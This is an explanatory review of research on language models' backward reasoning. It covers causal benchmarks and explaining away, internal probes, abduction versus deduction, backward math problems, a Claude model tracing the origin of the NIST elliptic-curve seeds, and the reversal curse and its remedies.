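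High scores on older tests are less convincing. CLadder, the benchmark behind the text scenarios in CausalBench, asks yes-or-no questions of ten types, including explaining away. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that early models scored slightly above chance on it and that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%. However, a random forest, a simple statistical model, reached 87% after training on surface features of the questions. Many questions about the effect of a treatment, for example, can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease".

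Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and the description of the causal structure from the questions. This lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They think the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data, which have been public since 2023. The drop could also be small because the remaining sentences still state how likely one thing is given another, which hints at the structure. Either way, a high CLadder score is weak evidence of backward inference. ProteinWorld is better evidence because its facts and probabilities are new each time.

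### Explaining away without numbers

A model can also fail at explaining away without making an arithmetic mistake. Dettki and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro short stories with two causes and a common effect, but no probabilities. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The models rated from 0 to 100 how likely one of these three was after learning about one or both of the others. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 48 students who did the same task in an earlier experiment.

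All four models correctly rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present. Only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away, and both did so more strongly than the students. Given that the effect had occurred, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly rated one cause as more likely if the other was present. Without information about the effect, they also treated the causes as connected, more so than the students did. A general tendency to treat events as occurring together would explain both errors and these two models' correct forward answers.

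Most later models do explain away. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, found it in 27 of 30 models, counting some models several times at different settings. She measured it as the probability of one cause when the other is absent minus its probability when the other is present, with the effect present in both cases. This difference is 0.9 in the website example and was 0.09 for the students. It was larger than the students' in 24 of the 30 models. OpenAI's o3 explained away perfectly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only with a chain of thought.

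Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, then replaced the names in the stories with random strings and added irrelevant text. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, but a chain of thought largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of answers stayed much the same throughout, so it was not relying on what it knew about cities or religion.

The stories leave out how common and how strong the causes are, so the results don't establish that models are now better at this than people. Suppose a student assumes that each cause is present half the time and produces the effect half the time, and that the effect also occurs 40% of the time for other reasons. The correct probability of a cause is then 0.64 if the other is absent and 0.55 if it is present, a difference of 0.09, which equals the students' average. If each cause instead works 90% of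 the time and other reasons account for only 5%, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.52. The models' answers mostly fit strong causes and few other influences, while the students' answers fit weaker causes and more outside influences.

So weak explaining away is not necessarily an error here, although other research has found that people do less of it than they should. The students also rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. That is harder to defend, because the task presented the causes as independent. Most of the newer models avoided this mistake.

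### Did the model fail to infer the answer or to express it?

A model could infer the correct answer and still give a wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie*, which found that models did better when they chose between arrows than when they answered yes or no, also examined the models' internal activity. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from that activity, on questions whose text agrees with common sense. They then applied it to 80 questions whose text contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The probe recovered the answer that the text supported at least about 97% of the time in every model, while the models' own answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

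*Causal Tongue-Tie* concludes that the models encode the right answer but fall back on common sense when they reply. Both parts of this conclusion have problems. Qwen2.5 7B was right on only 54% of the questions that agree with common sense, so it can't simply have been repeating common sense. Two of the other models answered yes to all 80 questions. The probe may have detected the format of the question instead of the correct answer, since the two partly coincided, as the paper acknowledges. When the researchers trained the probe on one wording and tested it on others, its accuracy fell to 67% on average.

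They also tried to correct 42 of Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers by replacing its internal state with the state from a similar question it had answered correctly. This fixed 24 of them, compared with 13 when the replacement came from a random question. But they made the swap in the last layer, just before the output, so the swap may only have copied the other question's answer.

The choice between arrows is stronger evidence because the models themselves gave the right answer there. The correct arrow seems to have always been option A, which would help a model that prefers the first option, but such a preference can't fully explain the result. When option A was "Yes" and option B was "No", Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly less than 40% of the time, even though A was again always right.

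Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, used a better-controlled set of questions. They wrote 49 pairs in which the evidence is word-for-word identical but the causal question changes. In one pair, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade math before some of the schools adopted a program. This supports comparing the groups' later sixth-grade results, but not their ninth-grade results. The model must classify the evidence as favoring a claim, challenging it, leaving it unresolved or concerning a different question. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so a model can't succeed by reacting to how favorable the evidence sounds.

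Probes recovered 21 pairs from Qwen2.5 7B, 21 from Qwen3 8B and 18 from Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5's own top-scoring answers were right for only 4 pairs. Some of this difference arises because the probe was trained on 144 labeled examples that the model didn't have. When Kong and Li trained a similar classifier on the model's scores for the four options, it recovered 8 pairs. Comparing 21 with 8 is fairer and still suggests that some information doesn't reach the answer. However, the probe failed on more than half of the pairs, and the model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read.

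Researchers can separate inference from expression in current models without looking inside them. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of past cases, then asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case and, separately, for a decision with stated costs. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the simplest problems. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time even when the prompt stated the probability, so it can choose wrongly even when it has the right probability. On harder problems with reasoning turned on, the errors came mainly from the models' probability estimates. Some of these estimates may have been reasonable guesses, because the prompt didn't say what kind of rule connected the cases to their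 outcomes.

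## Are models worse at finding explanations than at drawing conclusions?

In tests that include both, language models have mostly been worse at finding explanations than at drawing conclusions. But the best-matched comparison used models from 2023 and 2024 and did not let them reason in writing. Newer tests mostly cover explanations alone. In these, models do well when they choose from a list of explanations and worse when they have to come up with one, though part of that difference comes from how the tests score answers. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the cause of something that had puzzled cryptographers for decades.

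### The same sentences, two questions

Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Abduction infers a hypothesis that would explain an observation. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced abduction as a separate kind of inference, noticed that swapping two sentences turns one into the other:

| | Deduction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | All things that were in the bag are white. | All things that were in the bag are white. |
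| Also given | These balls were in the bag. | These balls are white. |
| Inferred | These balls are white. | These balls were in the bag. |

The deduction is certain, but the abduction is only a guess, since white balls can come from other places. The guess is still sensible, because we would expect the balls to be white if they came from the bag.

Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, used this relation to compare the two kinds of inference. They wrote 216 pairs of premises and asked two questions about each: what would explain the second premise, and what follows from both premises together. The answer options were always a statement, its negation and "neither".

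For every pair, exactly one of the two questions has an answer other than "neither". For example, suppose the rule is that everything in the bag is white, and we have some white balls. Having been in the bag would explain the balls' color, but we can't conclude anything about where they were. If the rule is instead that everything white was in the bag, we can conclude that the balls were in the bag, but this doesn't explain why they are white.

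The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without worked examples in the prompt and then with eight of them.

| Model | Abduction | Deduction | Abduction, with examples | Deduction, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0 | 33.8 | 29.6 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.7 | 72.2 | 28.7 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5 | 43.5 | 28.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0 | 53.2 | 75.5 | 84.7 |

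All four models did better on deduction than on abduction, with and without examples. On abduction, only Llama 3 70B with examples scored above 50%, which a model could get by always answering "neither".

Without examples, GPT-4 chose the right explanation in 90 of the 108 problems that had one. In the other 108, where the correct answer was "neither", it never gave that answer, and in 103 of them it chose the statement that followed from the premises. So GPT-4 could usually find an explanation, but it mistook consequences for explanations when there was none.

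This mistake is understandable, because the prompt asked for the most reasonable hypothesis and a statement that follows from the premises is certain to be true. People might make the same mistake, but Abe and colleagues tested only models. They also limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought. In the ProteinWorld test, the newer models that calculated the probabilities of hidden causes exactly needed a chain of thought to do so.

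The plausibility of the rules also affected the results. One plausible rule was that everyone who had a fun time is smiling, and one implausible rule was that everything made in a sweet restaurant is spicy. Given no examples, GPT-4 got 47% of the abduction problems right with plausible rules and 35% with implausible ones. On deduction, it got 74% and 68%. The other models also did better with plausible rules, except for the smaller Llama 3 on deduction. But each group had only 66 problems, so GPT-4's 12-point difference on abduction amounts to eight problems. And because both tasks used the same rules, the rules' plausibility can't explain why abduction was harder overall.

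### Choosing an explanation or coming up with one

Picking one of three diagnoses is easier for a doctor than thinking of the diagnosis herself. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, calls these tasks hypothesis selection and hypothesis generation. It treats abduction as generation followed by selection. COPA and the white-ball test cover only selection.

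The survey also pools results from three earlier studies that tested models on several kinds of reasoning. Median accuracy was 80% on deduction and 42.5% on abduction. Most combinations of model and method scored below 50% on abduction even though they did well on deduction, so a high deduction score is weak evidence of skill at abduction. However, the studies tested deduction and abduction on different datasets, which may differ in difficulty and in the number of options. Salimi and colleagues warn that few experiments have tested the same model on both under the same conditions. They also mention a 2023 review in which Luo and colleagues found that abduction was easier for models than deduction.

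The survey's own experiments compare selection with generation in 11 models, the newest being GPT-5.4. The contrast is clearest on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases. GPT-5.4 ranked the right diagnosis in its top three in 98.7% of cases when it was given a list of possible diagnoses, but named it in 63% of cases when it had to come up with three itself.

Generating a hypothesis is harder when more hypotheses are possible. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on AbductionRules, where the missing fact or rule is short and the context narrows it down, but only 21.5% on ProofWriter, where several different facts could fill the gap. Choosing among given hypotheses can also be hard. On murder mysteries from the MuSR dataset, GPT-5.4 identified the culprit 61% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

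*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) extended this work to 27 datasets and eight newer language models. The table shows the percentage of answers the four larger models got right without a chain of thought, on one selection task and four generation tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what happened between two events (ART) | 88 | 94 | 91 | 90 |
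| Name the disease in a case report (MedCaseReasoning) | 62 | 54 | 49 | 42 |
| Name the missing fact in a system of rules (ProofWriter) | 37 | 40 | 42 | 34 |
| Name the group behind a cyberattack (AthenaBench) | 30 | 44 | 26 | 20 |
| Find the fault in a cloud computing system (Cloud-OpsBench) | 6 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The last task is a realistic version of working out why a website went down. The model has to decide which data to request and correctly identify both the type of fault and the faulty component.

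Two of the datasets, ART and e-CARE, have both a selection and a generation version. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 38.2% on ART and from 82.8% to 47.5% on e-CARE when the models had to write the explanation instead of choosing it. These drops overstate the difference, because blind guessing between two options gets 50%. As a share of the possible improvement over guessing, selection accuracy is 69% on ART and 66% on e-CARE, which reduces the gaps from 46 and 35 points to 31 and 18.

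The scoring may account for much of the remaining difference. A language model graded each explanation by comparing it with a reference answer, so it could reject a good explanation that the dataset's writers had not thought of. In the survey's test on ART, GPT-5.4's explanations won 71% of comparisons with human-written ones. That test used a different measure and a stronger model than most of those in AbductionBench, but it suggests that a 38% score doesn't mean most of the explanations were bad. The medical cases are better evidence that generation is harder, because the question of which disease a patient has usually has a more definite answer than the question of what happened between two events in a story.

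A chain of thought helped with some explanations and hurt with others. It helped most when the model had to combine several given facts. On a logic task called NeuLR, it raised the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 from 13% to 68%. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to propose mechanisms for findings about materials, a chain of thought lowered its score from 77% to 65%. Longer chains were also associated with lower accuracy, but this may be because harder problems make models write more.

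AbductionBench has no matching deduction tasks, so it can't show whether these models are still worse at finding explanations than at drawing conclusions. It does show that in the cyberattack task, the models rarely corrected a wrong first answer. The evidence arrived over four to six turns, and the model named a suspect after each. In 78.5% of the 400 trials, it named the same suspect every time. Since only about 20% of the final answers were right, the models must have kept the same wrong suspect throughout at least 240 trials. They went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven trials.

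The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning for this task, or set it to the minimum for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so models may revise their hypotheses more in normal use. A model with little knowledge of a group would also fail to recognize it, however much evidence it received.

### Noticing a change and naming its cause

Models can also notice that something is wrong without being able to tell what. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, tested this with a framework called Elenchos. They gave models a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for defining and applying functions), and a copy in which they might have altered some rules. The models had to decide whether the copy differed from the original and, if so, which rule changes were responsible.

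Leading models often recognized that the system had changed but struggled to identify the change. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. More time to reason helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

Naming a change is harder than detecting that something changed. Suppose a broken calculator gives 7 for 2 × 3. That one result is enough to show that something is wrong, but the calculator could be adding 1 to every result, only to products, or only to products involving 3. Telling these apart takes more trials, chosen so that the hypotheses predict different results. Multiplying 4 by 5, for example, would test the last one. Some of the gap in Elenchos therefore comes from the problem itself. A guess is also much more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question about whether something changed than on a question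 about which rules changed.

### Arithmetic with a missing number

Many backward questions have several good answers, but arithmetic problems avoid this. For example, a library has 4 shelves with 12 books each and lends out 9. How many books are left? The forward solution follows the order of the text, first 4 × 12 = 48 and then 48 − 9 = 39.

For the backward version, we hide the number of shelves and state that 39 books are left. We can find the missing number by adding 9 to 39 to get 48, then dividing by 12 to get 4, which undoes the original steps in reverse order. We could also solve the equation 12x − 9 = 39, whose only solution is x = 4.

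In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) converted three sets of school math problems this way. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of four models from 2023 solved in each direction, using a chain of thought.

| Model | Forward, GSM8K | Forward, SVAMP | Forward, MultiArith | Backward, GSM8K | Backward, SVAMP | Backward, MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 97.8 | 38.6 | 43.9 | 54.8 |
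| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.4 | 79.1 | 97.0 | 10.8 | 20.4 | 14.5 |
| PaLM 2 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 95.7 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.0 | 70.3 | 89.2 | 6.8 | 20.3 | 11.0 |

Each backward problem has exactly one answer, so neither ambiguity nor base rates can explain these drops. A perfect reasoner would score 100% in both directions, which makes the entropy floor zero, so the gap must come from the models.

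Models' difficulty with backward math problems, which give the answer and ask for a missing number, seems to come largely from how they set up the problem. Deb and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each problem before solving it, putting an x in place of the missing number and including the known answer. On MultiArith, this raised its backward score from 14.5% to 71.7%, while rewriting without an x raised it to only 40.5%. On GSM8K, which has harder problems, rewriting with an x raised the score from 10.8% to 36.1%. So GPT-3.5 could do much of the math once it had turned the backward problem into an ordinary one with an unknown.

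Deb and colleagues also had the model check its backward answers by working forward. The model fills in the blank with its answer, solves the resulting problem and compares the result with the known one. If they differ, it tries again. With 5 shelves, for example, the library would have 51 books left instead of 39, so 5 must be wrong. Adding this check to the rewriting brought GPT-3.5 to 41.8% on GSM8K and 84.8% on MultiArith. A combination of several methods, including an outside equation solver, reached 65.3% on GSM8K, above GPT-3.5's forward score of 58.4%. But the combination used nine attempts per problem, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

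Backward questions can also be used to check forward answers, as in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023). In one example, the problem is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. A model answered 23 in 24 of 40 attempts and 21 in the other 16, so a majority vote would choose 23. The researchers then hid the 69 and asked the model what the sum would be if the smallest number were 23, and again if it were 21. In ten attempts each, the model always answered 75 for 23 and 69 for 21. The second sum matches the hidden number, so the check favors 21, which is correct.

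To combine the two sources of evidence, they take the share of forward votes that an answer received and its share of the successful backward checks, and score the answer by

√(forward share × backward share)

This gives a score of √(0.4 × 1), or about 0.63, for 21 and nearly zero for 23. The right answer, 21, scores highest even though most of the forward attempts were wrong.

In this example, the backward question is also the easier one. It only requires adding 21, 23 and 25, while the original question requires finding three numbers with a given sum. Even in arithmetic, then, backward questions are not always harder. Their difficulty depends on which number is missing and on whether finding it means carrying out the steps in the text or undoing them.

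Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), in *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a broader version of the problem, in which a model has to reconstruct the question that led to an answer. Their tasks covered symbolic reasoning, reading comprehension and common sense. The models understood different kinds of input well but could not always reason backward. Instructing them to reconsider the structure of the problem helped, which agrees with the earlier results on rewriting. But many questions can have the same answer, so ambiguity may be part of the difficulty. It is unclear how much of the 2023 drop remains in today's reasoning models. The remaining drop may be small, since these models can write down an equation without being told to.

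### Checking a cause by running it forward

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes a much harder backward problem. ECDSA, a widely used method for signing digital messages, relies on elliptic curves. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves for it. Each came with a seed, a long number that a scrambling function turns into one of the curve's coefficients. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected it had tried many seeds until it found curves with a secret weakness.

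The best-known explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody could find the sentence. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning this theory. In under 30 minutes, the model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock.

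This was a generation task, and leaving out the theory may have helped, since the models in AbductionBench rarely gave up their first hypothesis. The result shows that a frontier model can find a hidden cause that people had missed. It doesn't show how often one would, because it is a single success and companies have less reason to publish the problems their models fail to solve.

The answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the proposed cause forward and see whether it produces the effect. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a reward for the answer three years earlier, did this with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The program starts the generator with a given time, produces 20-byte sequences, and tries each as a seed until one gives a valid curve. When he started it with 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd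 sequence was the seed of P-256, one of the published curves. Six such starting times reproduced ten published seeds.

A match like this could hardly be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so trying the first 7,000 sequences for each second gives about 440 billion candidates. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. If the theory were wrong, the probability of finding a particular published seed among the candidates would be roughly 3 in 10³⁷.

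The same point follows from Fernbach and Darlow's formula for backward inference, which includes A, the probability that the effect occurs without the proposed cause. When A is practically zero, the probability of the cause given the effect is practically 1, unless the cause was almost impossible to begin with. This is why nobody needed a good estimate of how often NSA employees use the clock to generate seeds.

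Forward checks are usually weaker than checking a seed, because only one seed would produce the same long output. Engineers who suspect that an overload crashed their website can send the same traffic to a copy of it. If the copy crashes, the traffic could have caused the original crash, but a faulty update could have too. To judge which did, the engineers also need the base rates of overloads and faulty updates, or evidence that only one of them would leave, such as an error message from the new code.

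Running a cause forward can also show what it fails to explain. Valsorda's six starting times produce 21 acceptable seeds, but only ten were published, and he found no good reason for skipping the others. A bug in the original program may have rejected valid curves about half the time. The skipped seeds give little support to the suspicion about the NSA, though. Even if the agency had been free to choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds for each, it would have had only about a billion options, while the one concrete method anyone had described for choosing a weak curve relied on about 10²¹.

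## Why do models fail to recall a learned fact in reverse?

Models fail to recall a learned fact in reverse because training on a sentence mainly teaches them to predict what comes later from what comes first. In a 2023 study, models that had learned invented facts in one order almost never correctly answered questions that required the opposite order. Recent models do much better on real facts, probably because their training data includes many of those facts in both orders. In a 2026 test, GPT-5 recalled 83% of facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank to two percentage points.

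### Invented celebrities and real ones

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with fictional celebrities. For 30 of them, the training sentences always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then asked about each person in both directions, using new wordings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest GPT-3 model.

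| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Names are easier to reproduce exactly than descriptions, which partly explains the 50%. But the gap remains when the answer is a name in both cases. GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the description came first in training, and never when the name came first.

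A model could score zero and still have learned something, for example if it always ranked the correct name second. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the correct name and to a random name, given a description. The correct name was no more probable in any of the four model sizes they tested.

They also tried to help the models by adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. This didn't help, and neither did using more data or switching to Meta's Llama 1. Llama 1 models also failed to reverse instructions. They gave the specified answer to a question more than 80% of the time if the instruction mentioned the question first, but less than 7% of the time if it mentioned the answer first.

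The second half of the study used real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. But when given the parent's name and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though it had ten attempts at each question and needed only one right answer.

This comparison is less convincing than the one with invented celebrities. The researchers asked for the child only when GPT-4 had already named the parent, so they selected facts it could recall in the forward direction. The reverse question can also be harder because a famous person's name usually identifies one person, while many people may share the parent's name, and some of them also have children. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data.

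### A problem with recall

Models can usually reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put the sentences about invented celebrities in GPT-3's prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked for the reverse. Three of the four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, and the smallest scored 100% in one and 96.7% in the other. So GPT-3 could do the logic, and it failed only when it had to retrieve the fact from its weights, starting from the end of the sentence it had learned.

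Very small models may also have trouble with the logic of reversing a relation. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, complete prompts of the form "A is the father of B. B is the son of". It gave the right name only 6% of the time. After further training on relations in 50,000 invented families, it was right 99% of the time, including for people it had never read about.

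Reversing a name and a description is different from inferring a cause from its effect. "Uriah Hawthorne" and "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" refer to the same person, so reversing them doesn't require a base rate. But the probability that an overload caused a website to crash depends on how common overloads are. The reversal curse is therefore not evidence that models are bad at inferring causes, though it can still affect causal questions when the answer has to come from the weights. A model that has read this fact only as "A worn pump causes error 417" may be unable to say what causes error 417, even if it could easily answer with that sentence in its prompt.

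Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models fail because of word order or because they haven't learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. Suppose the training text states that Adam is the father of Ben. "Who is the son of Adam?" requires the inverse relation, but the answer still comes after Adam, as it did in training. "Who is the father of Ben?" uses the original relation, but the model has to produce Adam after Ben, the reverse of their order in training.

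The models did well on the first kind of question, with accuracy above 95% under the best training conditions, but far worse on the second. The results for "friend", which means the same in both directions, were similar to those for "father" and "son". So the models could handle inverse relations and failed because of the order. This is good evidence about small models trained on simple, repetitive text, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test for a reversal gap in models trained on ordinary text.

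### What training does to the weights

Berglund and colleagues suggested that training on "A is B" changes how the model represents A, so that A leads to B, but that nothing in this training requires a change in how the model represents B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim for a very simple example of a transformer, the type of network that most language models use.

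Their model reads a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and gives every possible answer a score:

score = ½ × (weight from the name to the answer) + ½ × (weight from the relation to the answer)

We can think of the weights from names as a table with four blocks: wives to husbands, husbands to wives, wives to wives, and husbands to husbands. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" increases the weight from Alice to Bob, and training on other couples fills in the rest of the wives-to-husbands block. Husbands appear only as answers, so nothing fills in the husbands-to-wives block, and it ends up at zero.

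If we now ask for Bob's wife, the weights from Bob to Alice and to every other wife are all zero. The relation can't break the tie, because it contributes the same amount whether the question is about Bob or another husband. The theorem states the result as a difference between two scores:

score(Bob's wife) − score(any other wife) = 0

The proof assumes a single-layer model that always gives the name and the relation equal attention, and whose internal dimension is at least that of the word vectors. It also assumes that the vectors for different names are orthogonal and that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". Finally, it requires that there are at least two couples, that training proceeds in small steps until the loss is low, and that a certain minimization problem has only one solution. Ma and colleagues trained such a model on ten pairs, and its weights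 matched the theorem's predictions.

The assumption about names matters most for real models. If the names Alice and Bob have nothing in common, what the model learns about Alice doesn't affect what it has learned about Bob. In a large language model, a name usually consists of several tokens, and the representations of different names overlap, so some learning could carry over. The theorem explains why the reversal curse naturally results from ordinary training, but it doesn't prove that large models must have it.

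### Teaching a model that Alice is Alice

To fix this, Ma and colleagues propose adding sentences to the training data that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call these sentences an identity bridge. In the simple model, the bridge is enough to make Alice score higher than every other answer when the model is asked for Bob's wife, even though no training sentence leads from Bob to Alice.

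This works because, when several sets of weights fit the sentences equally well, training in this model tends toward the set with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a table's size that tends to be smaller when the rows are multiples of each other. For example, suppose that in a table for a single couple, the training sentences require certain weights to be 1, and we can choose the weight from Bob to Alice.

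| Training sentences | Alice to Alice | Alice to Bob | Bob to Bob | Norm if Bob to Alice is 0 | Norm if Bob to Alice is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Forward and identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 2 |

With forward sentences only, filling in the weight from Bob to Alice would raise the norm from 1 to 2, so the weight stays at zero. With the identity sentences, filling it in lowers the norm from 2.24 to 2, because both rows become the same. The theorem applies the same idea to tables with more couples.

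In a real model, the remedy works only partly. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on 100 couples, made by randomly pairing real first names. With forward sentences only, the model almost never named the wife when given the husband. It did so about 50% of the time when they added the bridge "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. The plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help. The bridge that worked gives the model more information than the plain sentence, since it shows that "wife" is the inverse of "husband" and makes Alice the answer to a question about a wife. So the success on Llama isn't a direct test of the theorem.

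The model also learned to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob, and this shortcut competed with the right answer. Longer names lowered accuracy, from close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to about 10% when they were three-token names.

### Reversed text and hidden words

A more direct remedy is to train on text in both orders. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues proposed adding reversed training text, which they called reverse training. Zhu and colleagues trained models on text that stated some invented people's jobs both ways, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A". The models then answered questions about jobs almost equally well in both directions.

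This has limited use because the model has to see each fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues found that seeing other facts in both orders wasn't enough. Natural paraphrases also take work to write, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that reversed text can distort the statistics of the language that the model learns.

Another option is to stop predicting text from left to right. A masked diffusion model learns by filling in randomly hidden words, using the words on both sides. To write, it starts with hidden words and fills them in gradually, in any order. Such models suffer much less from the reversal curse. In Zhu and colleagues' test, a diffusion model scored about four points higher on average on reverse questions than on forward ones.

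*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on hidden words only partly explains why these models are better at recalling facts in reverse. When the first name in "Alice's husband is Bob" is hidden, the model learns to predict Alice from Bob, but with Bob to the right of the gap. In the test question, "Bob's wife is" followed by a gap, Bob is to the left. Learning to use a word on the right doesn't automatically teach a model to use it on the left.

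Their answer is that a transformer can store a connection separately from the positions of the words. In a model with one layer, the amount that Bob adds to Alice's score is a product:

(attention that the gap gives to Bob) × (strength of the connection from Bob to Alice)

In many current models, a word's position affects only the first factor. Training with Bob on the right increases the second factor, and a question with Bob on the left uses the same increased value. The gap must also give Bob enough attention in both cases. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two positions are positively correlated on average, given some assumptions about how the model's internal vectors vary.

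The researchers tested the theory on one-layer models that learned to pair lowercase letters with capitals, with the lowercase letter always first in training. The models then had to produce the lowercase letter from the capital, with the pair in the trained order or reversed. In reverse, an ordinary autoregressive model got 0% right, while the diffusion model got between 34% and 56%, depending on sequence length. Changing how the diffusion model represents positions changed the results as the theory predicts. In sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with a method that mixes the position into the stored connection, 43.1% with the most common method of keeping the two separate, and 99.8% with a method that makes the attention scores in the two positions perfectly correlated.

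LLaDA, a large diffusion model, showed similar signs. As Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned it on forward facts, it gave increasing probability to the right answers to reverse questions, though still less than to those for forward questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that diffusion models still sometimes fail to recall facts in reverse. Proposed reasons include names that span several tokens and facts that appear more often in one order in the training data.

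### One fact or two?

A person who learns that Bob is Alice's husband seems to learn a single fact that they can use in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for something similar in models that had overcome the reversal curse and found little sign of it. The models seemed to store the two directions separately.

The researchers compared three ways of training on four sets of invented facts. The first, ordinary next-token prediction, led to reverse accuracy near 0%. The second hid words and let the model use the text on both sides of each gap, as in the older language model BERT. In the third, an ordinary left-to-right model, usually Google's Gemma 3, read a sentence with some words hidden and then had to write out the full sentence. The table shows reverse accuracy in percent on three of the sets. For the last column, they never hid the entity that the reverse question asks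 for.

| Facts | Both sides visible | Hidden words, left to right | Answer never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column is the best evidence that the models store each direction as a separate entry. They learned to produce Alice only if they sometimes had to fill in Alice during training. If they had combined Alice and Bob into one two-way fact, practice at filling in Bob should also have helped them recall Alice.

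The researchers also examined the models' internal states just before the answer, for 20 facts asked in both directions. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. This evidence is weaker because two questions with different answers should produce somewhat different states anyway, and a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection.

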